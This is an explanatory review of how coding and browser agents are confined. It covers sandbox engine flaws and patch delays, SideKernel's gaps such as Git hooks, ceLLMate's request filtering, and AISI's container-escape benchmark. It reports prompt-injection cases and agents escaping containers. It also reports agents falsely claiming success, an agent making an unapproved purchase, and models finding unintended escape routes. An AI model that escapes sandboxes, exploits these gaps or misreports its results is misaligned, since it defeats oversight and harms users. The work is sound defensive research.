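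One of arrakis's 12 features concerns the host more directly. Its default image lets ordinary programs in the guest use virtualisation functions, which exposes more of the code that keeps guest and host apart. The authors confirmed this using only harmless queries. They planned to notify arrakis's developers before publication and didn't know whether the setting was intentional.

A small exposed surface can still contain serious flaws. Firecracker had the strictest system-call filter of those whose size could be read, yet two flaws that could let code affect the host became public in 2026. One was a memory error in a virtual device, and the other, in the jailer (the wrapper meant to contain a hijacked monitor), could let an attacker overwrite files on the host. Both were in Firecracker's own code. A system-call filter doesn't remove such errors, although it may limit what an attacker can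 do with them. The study found no published attack that used either flaw to take over a host completely.

### Why a clean record can mislead

The paper also lists the flaws published in the two years to 20 May 2026. There were four in runc, all of which could allow an escape, and three in gVisor, none of which could. Firecracker had the two already described, and Cloud Hypervisor had two, one of which could allow an escape. The paper lists none for libkrun, the engine in microsandbox.

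libkrun has the best of these numbers, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no published study that searched it for flaws. They also found no fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd or malformed inputs to see whether it crashes. When they searched libkrun's code for the word "fuzz", all five matches were names of variables for handling keyboard and mouse input. They therefore left libkrun out of the comparison of published flaws and called it unmeasured. Outsiders can't tell whether its developers have tested it privately.

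Cloud Hypervisor's developers have written 18 fuzzing programs, including one for the virtual disk, but their automated checks only compile these programs and don't run them. In 2026 a security researcher from the Qubes OS project, examining the code by hand, found a memory error in the virtual disk that could lead to a full escape. Running the disk fuzzing program regularly might have revealed the error earlier.

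gVisor has the most visible testing of the five engines, with a fuzzer that runs continuously and publishes its results. This affects its count too. Google often repairs flaws before assigning them a public number, and some that the fuzzer catches may never receive one. Published flaws therefore reflect how hard people search and what they choose to announce, as well as how many mistakes the code contains.

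The study's evidence on escape comes closest to favouring gVisor, the only product that met the authors' standard without reservations. To meet it, a product needed to have no published escape flaw in the two-year period and either continuous fuzzing or a tight filter. The authors still regard microVMs as the stronger type of isolation. None of the three microVM engines had continuous public fuzzing, so an operator had to choose between the stronger design and code that had been searched more thoroughly for flaws.

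### How long fixes take to arrive

A fix protects users only after it reaches the product. The developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor published nearly every fix on the day they announced the flaw. This is weak evidence of how fast they worked, because they usually delay the announcement until the fix is ready. Fixes for four recent gVisor flaws were available 165 to 458 days before the flaws received public numbers.

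The longer delays arose in the products, most of which stay on one version of their engine until a developer changes it. arrakis adopted version 44.0 of Cloud Hypervisor in February 2025 and still used it 471 days later, although twelve newer releases had appeared. Two of those releases contained important security fixes, but these had been available for only about 90 days and 7 days.

E2B's self-hosted version had used the same build of Firecracker for 399 days, so it lacked the fix for the memory error in the virtual device, which had been available for 44 days. gVisor users who follow its regular releases get fixes without delay. Daytona was also up to date, because its standard installation uses Docker's current packages, which include a recent runc. Operators who instead installed runc from Ubuntu's packages could wait indefinitely for three of the fixes, because Ubuntu had decided not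 to add them to the packaged version.

In May 2026, the product with the weakest isolation had current patches, while arrakis, which uses a virtual machine, had the oldest engine. These patching delays may have changed since, because a developer can end one by changing one version number.

An engine's version and any published fixes it lacks would be among the easiest facts for a status indicator to show. But a version number isn't always enough to tell whether a fix is present. E2B adds its own changes to Firecracker, and the paper reports that public information was not enough to tell whether E2B's build included the fix for the jailer. Customers of E2B's cloud service can't see the version at all.

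### Reading the right thread

Some checks are possible from inside a sandbox. gVisor's documentation suggests reading the kernel log. If gVisor is working, the log contains joke messages, such as "Forking spaghetti code...", that the Sentry generates on demand. This check would expose one failure that gVisor can't protect against, in which an attacker makes the container software start a container without gVisor. The kernel's name is also informative. It was the same as the host's in Daytona but different in the other four products.

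This kind of check establishes which kernel replied, but not whether the engine has a filter, because that filter is on the host's side. The authors nearly made a mistake about this with arrakis. A process can run several threads (sequences of instructions) side by side, and Linux records the seccomp filter for each thread separately. Monitoring tools often look at the main thread. The authors did the same in an earlier run, found no filter, and classified arrakis as having none.

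Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked all 33 of Cloud Hypervisor's threads and found filters on every one except the main thread. The main thread reads the start-up options and then creates worker threads, which run the virtual processors and imitate the devices. An attacker would most likely take over a worker thread, because the workers handle whatever the guest sends.

An indicator that read only the main thread would have raised a false alarm about arrakis, which had no filter on that thread but did have filters on its 32 workers. In a program with a filter on the main thread and none on the workers, the same indicator would have wrongly reported protection. Users would probably investigate a false alarm eventually, but they would have no reason to question a false report of protection. The corrected check showed that arrakis's workers had filters, but the tool couldn't read which system calls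 those filters allow.

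## SideKernel: a virtual machine for coding agents on a developer's own Mac

SideKernel, which Prasakis built at the Georgia Institute of Technology and described in October 2026, runs Claude Code in a microVM on a developer's own Mac. The agent therefore has its own Linux kernel, whereas Claude Code's built-in sandbox relies on the Mac's kernel.

Prasakis designed SideKernel around the obstacles that users said keep Mac developers from using such sandboxes. Several of its conveniences let through things that a stricter sandbox would block.

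### Who uses a sandbox

Prasakis surveyed 80 people online, of whom 68 used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) were using a sandbox, 7 had stopped, and 35 (51.5%) had never used one. He recruited respondents from his professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and online groups at his university, and he calls the results anecdotal. A third of the 68 worked in cybersecurity, so he expects sandbox use among developers in general to be significantly lower.

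Some of the people counted as non-users may have had a sandbox without thinking of it as one. Seven of the 35 said their coding agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. That could be right for Codex, but Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found no operating-system sandbox in OpenCode. The survey results don't show which agents these seven people used, or whether they had checked.

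Of the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight disliked having to set up their tools, settings and logins again inside the sandbox. Eight had trouble with networking, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties, but six of the seven former users said the security benefit had not been worth the effort.

Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered one, 11 knew of no good options, nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort, and only four had looked into it and found it too difficult (people could give more than one reason). An easier sandbox might therefore keep people who have already tried one, but it would do little for those who have never considered one. A sandbox that is on by default would reach them. Some may also think their own supervision is enough. In a survey for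 Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 63% of technologists rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

### Starting a session

A developer starts a session by typing `sclaude` in a project folder. A monitor program on the Mac, built on Apple's Virtualization framework, boots a new microVM from a small Linux kernel and a set of Ubuntu system files. SideKernel identifies the exact version of both by a hash computed from their contents, so an altered copy would not match. Inside the microVM, a small helper program starts first and connects the project folder, and then Claude Code runs alongside it.

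SideKernel runs the whole agent program inside the microVM, including the file tools and hooks that Claude Code's own sandbox leaves outside. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic originally built Cowork in a similar way but later moved the agent's main loop to the host for reliability and left only code execution in the virtual machine.

The developer and the agent work on the same copy of the project. When the agent opens a project file, the request passes from the guest to the Mac through VirtioFS, a system for sharing host folders with a virtual machine. SideKernel shares files this way so that nobody has to copy them back and forth, even though it exposes the host more, which Firecracker's developers avoided.

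When the session ends, the microVM disappears, but the changes to the project folder remain. Because the guest runs Linux, the agent can't use it to test native Mac applications. So far, Claude Code is the only coding agent SideKernel supports.

### What each convenience puts at risk

The table lists SideKernel's main conveniences and the risks Prasakis names for them. A port is a numbered address where a program accepts network connections.

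| Convenience | How SideKernel provides it | Risk Prasakis names |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works on the real project | shares the current folder for reading and writing | the agent may read, edit or destroy anything in the folder |
| Other files are available during a session | copies in each file after the developer approves it | none |
| Servers in the sandbox are reachable from the Mac | forwards newly opened ports automatically | a malicious agent can expose malicious services to the Mac |
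| Copy and paste work | connects the clipboard to Claude sessions | none |
| Claude works while the internet is blocked | a switch leaves only the model's address open | none |
| Packages and settings survive a restart | the `save` command stores them in a personal image | none |
| One login covers the Mac and the sandbox | a credential proxy uses the login stored on the Mac | none |

The list of risks is too short. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes similar conveniences in Docker Sandboxes, another microVM product for coding agents, and warns that some files in a shared folder run later on the host. Git hooks run when the developer commits code, build files run during a build, and editor settings can start tasks when the developer opens the project. An agent could plant code in any of them without exploiting a flaw in the virtual machine, and the developer would then run that code on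 the Mac with full rights. Changes to Git hooks are especially easy to miss because they don't appear in the usual list of changes.

The sandboxes built into Claude Code and Codex keep Git hooks read-only, but Prasakis mentions no such exception in SideKernel. An agent might therefore reach the host through Git hooks more easily from SideKernel than from the built-in sandboxes, even though SideKernel has its own kernel.

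The clipboard poses a smaller version of the same risk. Sandboxed code can write to it, so Docker tells users to check its contents before pasting on the host. A developer who pasted into the Mac's terminal without looking could run an attacker's command.

If an agent tampers with a program before the developer runs `save`, every later sandbox that starts from the personal image will contain the altered program. The agent may also be able to run `save` itself, because the command is inside the guest and Prasakis describes no approval step for it, only for extra files and for reopening the network.

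The developer decides on the Mac, outside the agent's control, whether the agent gets extra files. But SideKernel gives Claude instructions for requesting files, so a misled agent could ask for a sensitive one. The developer would then have to notice that the request made no sense for the task.

Other products limit the damage an agent can do to the project itself. In Docker's clone mode, the agent sees the repository read-only and edits a private copy, and the developer later fetches the changes from that copy. The agent can still read any passwords stored in the original folder. Shuru, another Mac sandbox, shares folders read-only by default and discards the agent's changes when the virtual machine stops, according to its documentation, superhq-ai's *shuru*. Both designs protect the originals but add a step before the developer can use the agent's work.

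### Keeping keys outside the sandbox

Each request from Claude Code to Anthropic's servers needs a key that identifies the user's account. SideKernel keeps this key out of the sandbox with a credential proxy, a program on the host that adds the key to outgoing requests.

Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how Docker Sandboxes lets an agent use a key without seeing it. The agent has only a placeholder, which sandboxed commands in Claude Code can also be given. When the agent sends a request, a proxy on the host checks whether the destination belongs to a known service. If it does, the proxy fetches the real key for that service, which on a Mac comes from the Keychain. It then writes the key into the request's authentication header, which proves who is sending the request, and forwards the request.

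SideKernel does this for Claude's credentials, after the developer has entered a password to let it use the Keychain. If the developer first logs in from inside the sandbox, the credentials are briefly stored there until SideKernel moves them to the Keychain. SideKernel doesn't yet do this for other secrets, so a database password in the project folder, for example, remains readable.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a credential proxy that their own company sells. From inside the sandbox, they looked for the key in environment variables, in 12 common file locations and in the headers of outgoing requests. They also contacted three services that send back whatever they receive, and found no key in the replies. A request to GitHub succeeded with the user's identity, so the lack of leaks was not simply due to the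 sandbox having no network access.

All 16 checks gave the expected result, but the SideKernel paper calls the test small, and the checks did not include harder cases, such as a permitted site that redirects the request elsewhere. A service can also repeat a key in its reply, for example in an error message. Docker's proxy masks keys it recognises in replies to requests that used a custom secret, but Docker says it can't guarantee that the proxy will catch every key.

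Keeping the key secret does not stop an agent from using it. If a GitHub key permits its holder to delete repositories, an agent behind the proxy can delete them without seeing the key. Kenney and colleagues scored the danger of a key with too many rights at 20 out of 25 without the proxy and 15 with it. These scores are their own judgements, but the small reduction makes sense because the key has the same rights either way.

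A proxy can restrict requests as well as add keys to them. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment whose proxy limits the destination, size and frequency of each agent's requests. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) go further by replacing access to a key with permission for narrowly defined actions. They built a prototype and set out a plan for evaluating it. Such limits could block a deletion that the key would allow, but somebody has to decide in advance which actions the agent needs.

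### The network switch

SideKernel's network switch blocks all outbound traffic except to `api.anthropic.com`, so Claude can still reach its model. The developer must approve reopening the network. SideKernel can't yet allow a package registry while blocking everything else, so the developer has to open the whole internet to install one package.

The only address SideKernel leaves open is the service through which Cowork leaked files to an attacker's account. The same attack could work in SideKernel if the credential proxy lets through a request that already carries the attacker's key. If the proxy replaces that key, the files go to the developer's own account. Docker's proxy overwrites the header that carries the key on encrypted requests. Vercel, which sells cloud sandboxes, says its proxy does the same to stop sandboxed code from substituting its own credentials. Prasakis says that SideKernel's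 proxy adds Claude's credentials, but not what it does with a key already in the request.

He planned for SideKernel to log the external addresses the agent contacted and the file and process events inside the sandbox, but he built neither log. A status indicator could therefore show that the microVM was running and the switch was on, but if the developer had opened the network for a package, it could not show what else the agent had contacted while it was open.

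An indicator based on a log of events inside the sandbox could be wrong, because a hostile agent with full privileges in the guest could alter the helper program or any log kept there. Evidence about the network would be more reliable if it came from the monitor or a proxy on the Mac.

### The 23 feature tests

Prasakis compared SideKernel with similar products on 23 tests of the three main obstacles in his survey. He selected the six sandboxes from a list of 22 that run locally on a Mac, use a microVM and provide a terminal for coding agents. He couldn't get one of them, VibeBox, to work. The table shows how many tests each of the other five passed.

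| Product | File sharing, of 9 | Networking, of 5 | Set-up, of 9 | Total, of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

A product passed a test if it had a documented, built-in way to do the task, however awkward. Prasakis chose this rule because he was judging his own product and wanted results that others could check. He recorded ease of use in separate notes. For example, Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM can forward ports, but the developer has to name the ports before starting the sandbox.

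The rule doesn't remove bias from the choice of tests, since Prasakis could add or change them while he developed SideKernel. Only SideKernel passed the two clipboard tests and the test for using an existing Claude login. Only Docker Sandboxes could list the sites contacted and store users' own secrets. SideKernel was the only one of the five that couldn't allow selected sites while blocking the rest. Every test counts equally, so a sandbox gets the same credit for letting users paste an image into Claude as for having an allowlist.

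The total is therefore a poor measure of security. Shuru gets no credit for protecting the shared folder by default. Shuru and Microsandbox also failed both tests for storing secrets, although Shuru's documentation and microsandbox's *Secrets* describe placeholders that keep real keys on the host. The tests required a designated store such as the Keychain, which may explain the result, but a developer reading only the scores could conclude that these products expose every key. None of the 23 tests was an attempt to break out of a sandbox. Prasakis wrote SideKernel's code with help from Claude, the model it is meant to confine, and the product has had no formal security review.

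## ceLLMate and the confinement of agents that operate a browser

SideKernel and the sandboxes before it protect the computer on which an agent works. But a computer-use agent reads the screen or a web page and then clicks and types, and its most consequential actions often take effect on the servers of shops, employers and email providers. Those servers accept the agent's requests because they come from a browser in which the user has signed in, and isolating the machine doesn't change that. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a sandbox that limits what an agent can ask websites to do.

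### An unwanted purchase from an isolated browser

In February 2025 a Washington Post columnist asked Operator, OpenAI's browser agent at the time, to compare egg prices. Operator used a browser on OpenAI's computers and had no access to his. He gave it his logins for grocery delivery services and, he wrote, didn't think about the credit cards he had saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to Instacart. A few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* lists as $31.43.

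This could have happened in a perfectly isolated virtual machine. When a customer signs in, a shop typically gives the browser a session cookie, a piece of data that the browser attaches to every later request to that shop. So Instacart had no reason to treat Operator's order differently from one the customer had placed himself. The network boundary couldn't have prevented the order either, because Operator had to contact the shop to see its prices.

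OpenAI had said in *Introducing Operator* that the agent should ask for approval before submitting an order. The company told the columnist that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards, and that it was examining why the agent occasionally didn't ask for confirmation. OpenAI had trained the model to ask, so the safeguard depended on the same model whose mistakes it was supposed to catch.

### The confused deputy

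Attackers can exploit the same authority. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI describes a test in which a user asked its Atlas browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent followed instructions hidden in an email and sent the user's resignation to the CEO instead. Atlas works in the user's own browser, but an agent in a remote browser with access to the same mailbox could have done the same.

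*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes such an agent as a confused deputy, a program that gets its authority from one party and its instructions for using it from another. In the original example, a compiler could write to a billing file but its user could not. The user named that file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it. A browser agent gets its authority from the user's signed-in session, and a web page can supply the instructions. Browsers normally stop a script on one site from reading pages on another, but an agent can read one site and then act on another.

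Hossen tested agents that used Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 on websites he had built. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page, but a two-sentence note on the page claimed that the work was blocked until someone cleared an access review. The note linked to a screen where an outside program requested access to the user's account. In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to finish any pending setup, and the note supplied an outside address that would receive the account's billing events. In all 73 runs with these notes and no defence, the agents approved the access or registered the address. They did neither in the 92 runs with a harmless note.

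The notes were direct and easy to see, so the result doesn't show how often attacks succeed in general. On an earlier version of the pages, a vaguer note in small print worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 4 of 10 runs. Direct attacks still succeeded 7 times out of 10 when that model was told explicitly that only the user's task could authorise an approval.

### What OpenAI's cloud browser isolates

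Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation recommends running such agents in a dedicated virtual machine or container and keeping account logins away from them. The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's current product for longer tasks, is isolated but lets the agent use accounts. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser runs on a separate cloud computer with its own cookies and sessions, and doesn't use the tabs, history, saved passwords, extensions or existing logins of the user's own browser.

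This protects the user's computer and limits the agent to accounts the user has deliberately opened to it. By contrast, OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends the Codex Chrome extension for tasks that need the user's existing Chrome profile, which may be signed in to many accounts unrelated to the task.

At launch, the cloud browser worked only on public pages and could not sign in or pay. OpenAI added sign-in on 25 August 2026, according to Notebookcheck. The user types the password into a form that sends it straight to the remote browser, without passing it to the agent's model. Before the form appears, a second model checks for signs of phishing. But the session stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user clears the site's data. The agent can use the account without access to the secret, as with SideKernel's credential proxy.

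Site permissions and confirmations are supposed to control what the agent does with an account. By default, ChatGPT asks before it visits a new website. Users can instead let ChatGPT approve sites that look safe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. A site permission works like an entry on a domain allowlist, so it applies equally to viewing a shopping cart and paying for the items in it.

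OpenAI says ChatGPT is designed to ask for confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial or legal commitment. This works only if something recognises that the next click is such an action, and the documentation doesn't specify whether anything outside the model does so.

The user can also take over the browser, but a task may continue after the user has closed the computer. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* reports that ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, had a watch mode that paused sensitive tasks when the user became inactive. The cloud browser's documentation mentions no such mode and advises users to review sensitive steps and important results.

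An indicator that showed only whether the remote computer was isolated would have shown no problem during the egg purchase. The columnist needed to know which accounts the agent could use and whether it could spend money in them.

### Why rules about clicks are hard to enforce

Meng and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets an agent click only at the coordinates (246, 1023). A different button may be at that point on another site, or on the same site after the window changes size. Naming the button instead doesn't solve the problem. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the page's scripts and the website's server decide what a click does, so the agent program can't predict it. The page may also change after the agent looks at it but before it clicks.

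An agent can also reach the same page in many ways. When Meng and colleagues blocked an agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, it could still search for the site on DuckDuckGo and click the result.

The browser normally has to send a website an HTTP request to change anything on it. The request has a method, an address and often some data. The method GET usually fetches a page, and POST usually submits something. On GitLab, a site for storing and sharing code, the browser adds a login key to an account by sending a POST request to an address ending in `/user_settings/ssh_keys`. A rule that blocks this request works whichever buttons the agent clicks.

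### From web requests to named actions

ceLLMate is a Chrome extension that checks each request before the browser sends it. The proxies in coding-agent sandboxes usually see only a site's name because the rest is encrypted, but an extension can inspect the request before encryption. The agent's model plays no part in the check, so misleading the model doesn't change the rules.

The extension interprets the requests using an agent sitemap, a file that names each of a website's security-relevant requests. Policies refer to these names. The table shows three entries from a sample sitemap for Amazon and the decision for each when a user asks the agent to view the cart and check out if the total is no more than $50.

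| Request | Name in the sitemap | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| GET the cart page | `ViewCart` | allow |
| POST a change to the cart | `UpdateCart` | block |
| POST the order | `PlaceOrder` | allow if the total is at most $50 |

The last rule can't be enforced from the request alone, because Amazon's order request doesn't contain the total. The extension instead reads the total from the checkout page and stores it until the order goes out. If the agent changed a quantity and ordered immediately, the stored total could be out of date. Meng and colleagues reduce this risk with a small proxy that slows down rapid actions, but a complete solution needs the website's cooperation. An agent could also get around the limit by placing two $49 orders, so a policy can restrict how often a request is allowed.

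### Who writes the policies

Meng and colleagues expect a website's developers to write the sitemap and a library of policies, although company administrators or trusted outside groups could also write policies. The user describes a task, and a language model identifies the websites named in it and selects the smallest set of policies that would allow the task. The model is given the task and the policy descriptions but no web pages, so a malicious page can't influence the selection. The user then confirms or changes the selection, which stays fixed until the user updates it.

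ceLLMate gives the agent no access to any website if the task doesn't name one. If the columnist had asked it for the cheapest eggs without naming a shop, it would have refused. If he had named Instacart, and Instacart had supplied suitable policies, the agent should have been able to search for eggs but not order them.

The weak point is that somebody has to write a sitemap for every site. Meng and colleagues argue that developers already maintain similar files, such as instructions for search engines, and have good reason to protect their users. They wrote a sitemap for GitLab by hand, covering 51 functions. Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026) object in *Prismata* that this approach doesn't scale to the whole web. Their system requires nothing from websites. A language model judges whether each button is relevant to the task, seeing only that button and the page elements that enclose it. In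 their tests, average attack success fell from 85.5% to 0.7%, while success on ordinary tasks fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. However, some of the rules depend on a model's judgement, and an attacker's text can occasionally appear among the enclosing elements the model sees.

Websites could instead offer agents named functions, so they wouldn't need to click. Meng and colleagues thought this was unlikely to happen soon. ChatGPT's desktop app now supports WebMCP, a proposed standard for such functions, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*. But ChatGPT may still click where a site offers no suitable function, so the standard doesn't confine it.

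### Protection and delay in the tests

Meng and colleagues first tested whether language models choose the right policies. On 209 shopping, travel and coding tasks, each of three models chose exactly the right set at least 94% of the time in every category. The errors aren't equally serious. Selecting too few policies makes the task fail, while selecting too many gives the agent rights it doesn't need. In one case, a model confused a wish list with a shopping cart. The user's confirmation is meant to catch such errors, but the study didn't test whether users notice them.

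The researchers tested enforcement on GitLab with two harmless tasks, commenting on an issue (a report of a problem) and upvoting one. Existing prompt injections rarely succeeded against current models, so the researchers wrote 12 scripts that directly attempted what an attacker in control of the agent might do, such as deleting projects, stealing access tokens and adding the attacker as a collaborator. ceLLMate blocked all 12.

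This is a demanding test of the extension, but every attack needed an action that the policy prohibited. The result shows that ceLLMate enforced its rules in these cases, but it doesn't establish that ceLLMate would stop the same share of real attacks. The researchers left out the benchmark's Reddit attacks, in which the agent posts a harmful comment, because posting comments is a legitimate action there. They also didn't measure how often agents still finish their work with ceLLMate on.

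Eleven page navigations on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without the extension, 14.94 seconds with 100 sitemap entries (7.25% longer) and 16.02 seconds with 300 (15% longer). The extension therefore added less than a fifth of a second per navigation, which users would hardly notice because the agent's model usually takes much longer to choose each action.

### What ceLLMate cannot cover

If a policy allows comments on GitLab issues, ceLLMate doesn't check their content, so an attacker's text could lead the agent to copy private information into a public comment using only permitted requests. Zverev and colleagues criticise ceLLMate for not tracking whether untrusted text influenced a request. Their own system, SPIDES, labels parts of a page as untrusted or confidential and hides them until the agent needs them. It asks the user before letting untrusted text influence an important action or confidential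 data go to an unauthorised site. It blocked every attack in their tests, but it relies on trusted websites to label their content correctly.

ceLLMate doesn't inspect WebSockets, the continuous connections that many sites use for live updates. It also assumes that the agent can't change browser settings and that no other extension interferes. An agent with a terminal might be able to contact a website without using the browser at all, so ceLLMate has to work alongside a machine sandbox. And if a sitemap is missing an action, protection for that action falls back to what it would have been without ceLLMate. An indicator that showed only that the extension was running would hide this gap. It would also have to show which sites have a sitemap and what the current policy allows on each.

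Some approvals are easier to check at the website. Hossen proposes telling the website, before the agent starts, exactly which program may access which account, or which address may receive data. The website then refuses everything else. It refused the agents' requests in all 70 attack runs and let all 73 authorised runs succeed. When the task named one account and the page requested another, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong approval in all five runs, and the website refused it each time. A filter in the browser might miss this error, because the request may not name the account.

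The website would need to know that an agent is acting and receive the user's authorisation through a channel that web pages can't influence. The cloud browser already signs its requests so that websites can recognise them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, but a signature doesn't show what the user authorised. Hossen also recommends that users get the website's decision directly instead of relying on the agent's summary. In two of 53 runs in which the website refused access, the agent reported that access was approved.

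## How the UK AI Security Institute tests containers against capable agents

The study of five sandbox products measured how much of the host each engine exposes, but it did not include escape attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has a benchmark called SandboxEscapeBench that tests whether agents can break out of containers, which many developers use to confine them. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) put language models into containers with deliberate weaknesses and counted how often they got out.

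### A container inside a virtual machine

If the container were the only barrier, an agent that escaped would have access to the tester's own machine. Marchand and colleagues therefore run the container inside a virtual machine, which acts as the host and holds a file containing a secret string. An agent that escapes from the container can read the file, but it is still inside the virtual machine.

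Inspect, the AISI program that runs the test, stays outside both layers. It passes the model's shell commands into the container and returns the output. When the agent submits a string, Inspect checks whether it matches the secret exactly. The agent's own account would be poor evidence of success, because DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 87% of the failed attempts that the researchers analysed, and GPT-OSS-120B in 67%.

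A correct string proves that the agent got out, but not that it used the weakness under test. During development, models found four routes that the researchers hadn't intended. Two used default login details in the virtual machine, and two used a different flaw in the outdated kernel that a task required. The researchers closed these routes and now check the transcripts of successful attempts for new ones. They also wrote a working solution for every task so they could tell a model's failure from a broken test.

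The method depends on the virtual machine containing the agent. Marchand and colleagues chose a virtual machine with no known vulnerabilities and excluded attacks on the hypervisor. Testing the virtual machine in the same way would require another layer around it.

### The toolkit and its three scales

AISI already had software for containing agents during its other evaluations. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from AISI in August 2025, describes three add-ons for Inspect. One runs containers with Docker. Another uses Kubernetes, a system for managing large groups of containers, and the third uses full virtual machines for high-risk tests. Other evaluators, including METR and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have adopted these add-ons with AISI's help, so a flaw in them could affect more than AISI's own tests.

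AISI runs only the commands in the sandbox and keeps Inspect and the connection to the model outside. SideKernel instead puts the whole agent program inside. AISI's setup keeps the scoring program out of the agent's reach, but Inspect still has to handle whatever comes back from the sandbox. AISI warns that agents may in future use injection attacks to try to reach Inspect's code.

The toolkit comes with a protocol for deciding how much isolation an evaluation needs. It classifies isolation on three separate scales:

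- Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can use and whether it can run code at all.
- Host isolation keeps the model from escaping to the host or damaging it.
- Network isolation controls the model's contact with other systems, including the internet.

SandboxEscapeBench shows why one overall grade would mislead. Its host isolation is strong, with two layers around the agent, but the agent has a shell, usually has administrator rights inside the container, and can connect to the internet. The label "runs in a virtual machine" would be true but would omit the open network, which can matter a great deal. In separate AISI cyber tests with live internet access, agents took 19 malicious actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to CyberScoop.

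### Eighteen known weaknesses

SandboxEscapeBench has 18 public tasks, each built around a documented kind of weakness. Four concern the software that manages groups of containers, eight concern the container software and its settings, and six concern the kernel. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* says the Institute also keeps a private set of tasks.

Eight of the 18 tasks involve only an unsafe setting, such as a container with far more privileges than it needs. The other ten involve a published flaw that an update would fix. A security expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 (a practised professional should need less than ten minutes) to 5 (one to two hours). Two more experts rated the tasks independently, and no two ratings of the same task differed by more than two points.

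The agent learns from its instructions that it is in a container, that it has permission to attack, and that its goal is to escape, but not which weakness is present. It has no web search. Nobody monitors it, so it doesn't need to be stealthy. In the first round, each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

### Results before and after Claude Mythos Preview

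OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest success rate of the nine models in the first round, at 50%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 49%. Both succeeded in every attempt on the two easiest levels and in 40% of attempts on the third. The paper reports no successes on the two hardest levels, although its full results list two successes by Opus 4.5 on a level-5 task.

Small models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 scoring 0.18. GPT-5.2 scored only 0.27 despite being newer than GPT-5. However, it stopped working before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed attempts, and nearly half of all its attempts contained refusals, so its score may reflect refusal as well as inability.

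Several stronger models came out within two months of the paper, so Marchand and colleagues updated it. They gave the new models 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original budget. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at least once on every task. The table breaks down the paper's full results by type of weakness and leaves out attempts that ended early because of errors.

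| Model | Tokens per attempt | Successes, unsafe settings | Successes, published flaws | Tasks solved at least once, of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 39 of 40 | 5 of 49 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 38 of 38 | 6 of 46 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 40 of 40 | 19 of 50 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 37 of 37 | 22 of 50 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 36 of 40 | 22 of 50 | 15 |
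| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 39 of 40 | 37 of 50 | 18 |

The update's 56% for Opus 4.5 differs from the earlier 0.49 because the two figures measure different things. The 0.49 matches 44 successes in 90 planned attempts, while the 56% matches 10 of 18 tasks solved at least once, although the paper calls it a percentage of "samples", its usual word for attempts. Mythos Preview's 100% is also the share of tasks solved at least once, so it is comparable to Opus 4.5's 56%. Mythos Preview's success rate per attempt, 0.84, is comparable to Opus 4.5's 0.49.

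Counting a task as solved after a single success favors the model. Mythos Preview solved one task in only one of its five attempts. If its chance of success was 20% per attempt, it would solve that task at least once in five attempts about two-thirds of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67), so a second series might well have ended at 17 tasks. But this count is the right one for a defender whose attacker can keep trying, and many attempts in the first round cost only about a dollar.

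The best early models could already exploit nearly every unsafe setting. The improvement is in exploiting published flaws, where the success rate rose from about one in eight for Opus 4.5 to about three in four for Mythos Preview. Some of this increase may come from the larger budget, because in the first round, multiplying the budget by a given factor added a roughly constant amount to the success rate. Either way, patching delays like those in the five products have become more dangerous.

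The difficulty ratings don't always predict models' results. Mythos Preview succeeded in 87% of attempts at level 5 but only 30% at level 4. Telling a model the weakness roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5 once it had used more than 100,000 tokens. Hiding the kernel's version from an agent might therefore slow some models down, but the kernel would still need patching.

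### What the benchmark leaves out of the odds

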